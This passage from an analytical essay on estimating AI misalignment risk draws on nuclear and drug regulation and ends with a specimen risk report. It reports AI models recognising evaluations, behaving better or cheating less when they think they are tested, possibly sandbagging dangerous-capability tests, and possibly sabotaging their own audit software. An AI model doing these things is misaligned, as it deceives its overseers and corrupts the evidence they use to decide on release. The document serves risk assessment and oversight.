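The first two experts give the same probability, but one has weighed all the evidence and the other knows almost nothing. The last two have the same evidence for a catastrophe, and their probabilities differ 250-fold only because one has far more evidence against it. The sceptics and the concerned group could in principle differ in this way, although Lohn thinks their arguments suggest they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is on each side.

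A Bayesian can accept this account of the die and still use probability. Suppose each hidden face is as likely to have a star as not. The die then has one, two, three or four stars with probabilities of 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8. The chance of rolling a star still lies between 1/6 and 4/6, the same limits as Belief and Plausibility, but the Bayesian also has a probability for each value and can act on the average, 42%. Lohn would object that nothing justifies the even odds, and that distributions usually impose such structure without good reason.

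The Bayesian's best answer is that a decision-maker who uses bounds also has to make an arbitrary choice, only later. In the running example, p ranges from 0.01 to 0.5. In Lohn's terms, that could mean evidence of 0.01 for misalignment, 0.5 against it and 0.49 ignorance. Lohn's formula then gives a probability of 0.02, while splitting the ignorance equally between the two sides gives 0.255. With h at its mean, the risk is 1.1×10⁻⁴ under Lohn's formula, which passes, and 1.8×10⁻³ under the equal split, which fails.

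Combining experts' views is also awkward. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of a catastrophe and another is 20% confident. If both assign their remaining confidence to ignorance, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. If they assign it to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 and another gives 0.03. Lohn considers it an important shortcoming that there are several rules, with varied and sometimes strange results.

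Lohn's main aim with Belief and Plausibility is to communicate risk better. Lohn does not claim that they are more accurate than probability, and notes that analysts have had more practice with probabilities. The argument that they improve communication is persuasive, and a developer can act on it with little effort by giving the evidence for and against each value of p and h, along with the range. The developer will still need a mean to apply a rule like the NRC's. For m and f, test data can support a distribution, so bounds would throw away useful information.

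### Audits that the model may recognise

Unlike a pump, an AI model might behave better because it is being tested. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, a model that recognises a test could mislead its testers by deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or by appearing more honest and cooperative than it would be in use. O'Brien reports that in AISI's tests Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

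Recognition matters to the miss rate m when a misaligned model has a reason to hide. Suppose that 80% of such models recognise the audit and behave well throughout, and that the audit misses the other 20% at the usual rate of 0.2. Then:

m = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84

For a misaligned model that does not try to hide, the miss rate m is still 0.2, so m depends on the kind of misalignment the audit is meant to detect. If all misaligned models tried to hide, passing the audit would lower the odds of misalignment only from 1:9 to about 1:10, and the mean of R would be 2.4×10⁻³.

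Repeating the audit would hardly help. If a model that recognises one audit recognises them all, test recognition is a common cause of failure across the audits, and the chance that five audits all miss the model's misalignment is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2⁵, which is still about 80%.

Recognising a test does not always change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in safety tests at OpenAI with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose to it improved its results substantially, while a wrong description worsened them. A sound model that misreads an audit could therefore fail it, which would raise f.

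A small experiment on a newer model had a different result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one rather obvious trap, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

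If the effect is real, it could matter a lot to an audit. A tester who runs the task ten times has a 1.6% chance of seeing no cheating if the cheating rate is 34%, and a 48% chance if it is 7%, assuming the runs are independent.

Developers have begun to measure whether models recognise tests, but not always how this affects their behaviour. Anthropic examined the internal workings of Mythos 5.2 during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour or in which direction. Without that information, readers cannot use the 43% figure to correct m.

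The British limit on claims from duplicate equipment suggests a partial remedy. An AI regulator could refuse to accept a claimed combined miss rate below, say, 0.2 for behavioural tests, however many are run, and require evidence that does not depend on what the model believes about its situation. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a mix of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, along with the limitations of each.

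Monitoring may not stay reliable either. AISI's researchers have been tracking the properties of AI models that make it possible to catch them misbehaving. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. A developer that relies on monitoring should therefore retest its monitors for each new model.

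### Models replaced within months

An AI developer would usually replace a model before gathering enough evidence about its behaviour. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, whereas a nuclear plant runs for decades and NICE can give a company up to five years to collect more data on a drug.

The developer can carry over its list of uncertainties, its formula and perhaps its estimate of f, and review what has changed. Anthropic already does something like this. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the company updated its alignment risk assessment "as a Delta", meaning as a change from the previous one. The NRC's rules for licence changes work similarly.

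The NRC also makes licensees track the cumulative effect of their changes, and AI developers would need to do the same. If each new model raised the risk by 20%, each increase might look small, but three of them would raise the mean in the example from 6.0×10⁻⁴ to just over 10⁻³.

The miss rate m carries over less well, because it depends on the model as well as the audit. In peralice's experiment, the extra line had little effect on Fable 5.1 but a large effect on its immediate successor. A developer that had measured m on the older model would have had no warning of this change. If a developer reuses old audit results, as reactor applicants can now reuse demonstration data, its list of differences between the models should include their ability to recognise tests. If that ability has improved, the developer should measure m again.

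### Who sets the line and who checks the estimate

The acceptance line in the example is invented, and no real one exists for AI. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (AI Now Institute), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap with limits of their own. They contrast this with nuclear power, where Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, roughly the risk people normally accept in daily life. Starr thought a technical expert's job in a democracy ended with measuring the risk. Elected representatives and regulators, drawing on expert advice, decided how much was acceptable.

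A nuclear limit would be in the wrong units for residual misalignment risk. Starr distinguished an individual's yearly risk of death from the risk to society of one event with many deaths. Residual misalignment risk is mainly the second kind, and it applies to each model. If developers released 100 models, each exactly at a limit of 10⁻³, the chance that at least one would cause serious harm would be about 10%. A public body would therefore have to limit the total risk across models as well as the risk from each one.

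Until such a body sets a line, developers can show how the answer depends on it. NICE asks companies for the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at more than one price per QALY. The equivalent for the example, with only h uncertain, would be:

| Acceptance line | Chance that R is above it |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 72% |
| 10⁻³ | 15% |
| 10⁻² | 0.3% |

This lets readers apply their own threshold, but it does not answer Khlaaf and Myers West's objection, because the company would still decide whether to release the model.

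Like AI developers, nuclear licensees and drug companies write their own assessments, but they cannot skip outside review. NICE makes its directors responsible for the quality of the economic models used in their areas. AI developers can mostly choose whether to have an outside review. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic bypassed the British testers for the first time with that model.

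Even when outside evaluators review frontier models, O'Brien writes, they lack the time and access to test them rigorously. Developers also use the models to help build and debug the software that tests them, so a misaligned model might be able to sabotage its own audit. This would be another common cause of failure, and adding more tests that run on the same software would not remove it.

Developers can make self-assessment easier to check. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks for evidence that a result is valid and an explanation of how the evaluators checked for problems such as a model exploiting flaws in the scoring. The same standard would suit a developer's own audit. An independent reviewer would still be needed, but could look for errors without repeating the whole audit.

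### A specimen report

The specimen below is for the running example's fictional model. Before the audit, the developer decided to compare the mean of R with the line. It sampled all four inputs and weighted each run by the probability of passing the audit.

Because the rule uses the mean, the tornado diagram and switching values hold h at its mean of 0.026 unless h is the input being varied. With h at its mean, the risk crosses the line when the audit misses 34% of misaligned models, compared with 95% when h was at the best guess of 0.01.

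| Item | Specimen entry | Regulatory precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and line | Release to selected customers for six months, with no further training and no new tools. The mean of R over the period of use must be below 10⁻³. The estimate is for a full release and takes no credit for these limits. | Yes for the rule and for narrowing the request (NRC). None for the line. |
| Assumptions and omissions | All kinds of misalignment are equally detectable and equally dangerous (R too low if the best hidden are the worst). Sound models stay sound (R too low if not). The audit tests for the kind that matters (R too low if not). Test recognition does not change behaviour (R too low if models hide). | Yes (NRC, NICE) |
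| Tornado diagram | p from 0.01 to 0.5: R from 5.6×10⁻⁵ to 4.6×10⁻³. h from 0.001 to 0.1: 2.3×10⁻⁵ to 2.3×10⁻³. m from 0.05 to 0.6: 1.5×10⁻⁴ to 1.7×10⁻³. f from 0.01 to 0.2: 5.8×10⁻⁴ to 7.1×10⁻⁴. The ranges for p and h rest on judgement. | Yes (NICE) |
| Switching values | Mean of h = 0.044, p = 0.16, m = 0.34, f = 0.44, each with the other inputs held constant. | Yes (NICE, NRC) |
| Distribution | Mean 1.0×10⁻³, median 2×10⁻⁴, 5th to 95th percentile 10⁻⁵ to 4×10⁻³. The chance that R is above the line is 19%. | Yes (NRC, NICE) |
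| Bounds over the imprecise prior | The mean of R runs from 5.6×10⁻⁵ to 4.6×10⁻³ for values of p between 0.01 and 0.5. With all inputs free within their ranges, R runs from 5×10⁻⁷ to 4×10⁻². The line falls inside both ranges. | Partial. The EU's food safety adviser accepts bounds in general; the NRC and NICE use them for narrower purposes. |
| Shared-error check | If 80% of misaligned models recognise the audit and hide, m is 0.84 and the mean of R is at least 2.4×10⁻³, however many times the developer repeats the audit. | Yes for common causes of failure (NRC, British regulator). None for a system that recognises its own test. |
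| What would change the decision | The developer will withdraw the model if a new test puts m above 0.34, if it confirms one case of deliberate concealment, or if an outside reviewer finds an unlisted assumption that takes the mean clearly above the line. | Yes for thresholds (NICE, NRC). None for treating concealment as grounds for withdrawal. |
| Monitoring | Staff review 100,000 randomly chosen sessions a month. If they find no serious violation, the rate is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. They also plant 59 known violations, all of which the monitors must catch. Permission ends after six months unless a reviewer renews it. | Yes (NRC monitoring, NICE managed access). None for testing whether the model evades the monitors. |

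An NRC reviewer would probably concentrate on the shared-error check, since the mean is already at the threshold and a credible alternative assumption more than doubles it. The developer would have to show that the alternative does not apply to its model. It could train some models to be misaligned and hide it, then audit them with and without clues that they are being tested. A miss rate well below 0.34 in both conditions would support the release, at least for misalignment of that kind. If the rate were higher with the clues, the reviewer would have good reason to refuse a full release, and the case for a limited one would depend on the monitoring.
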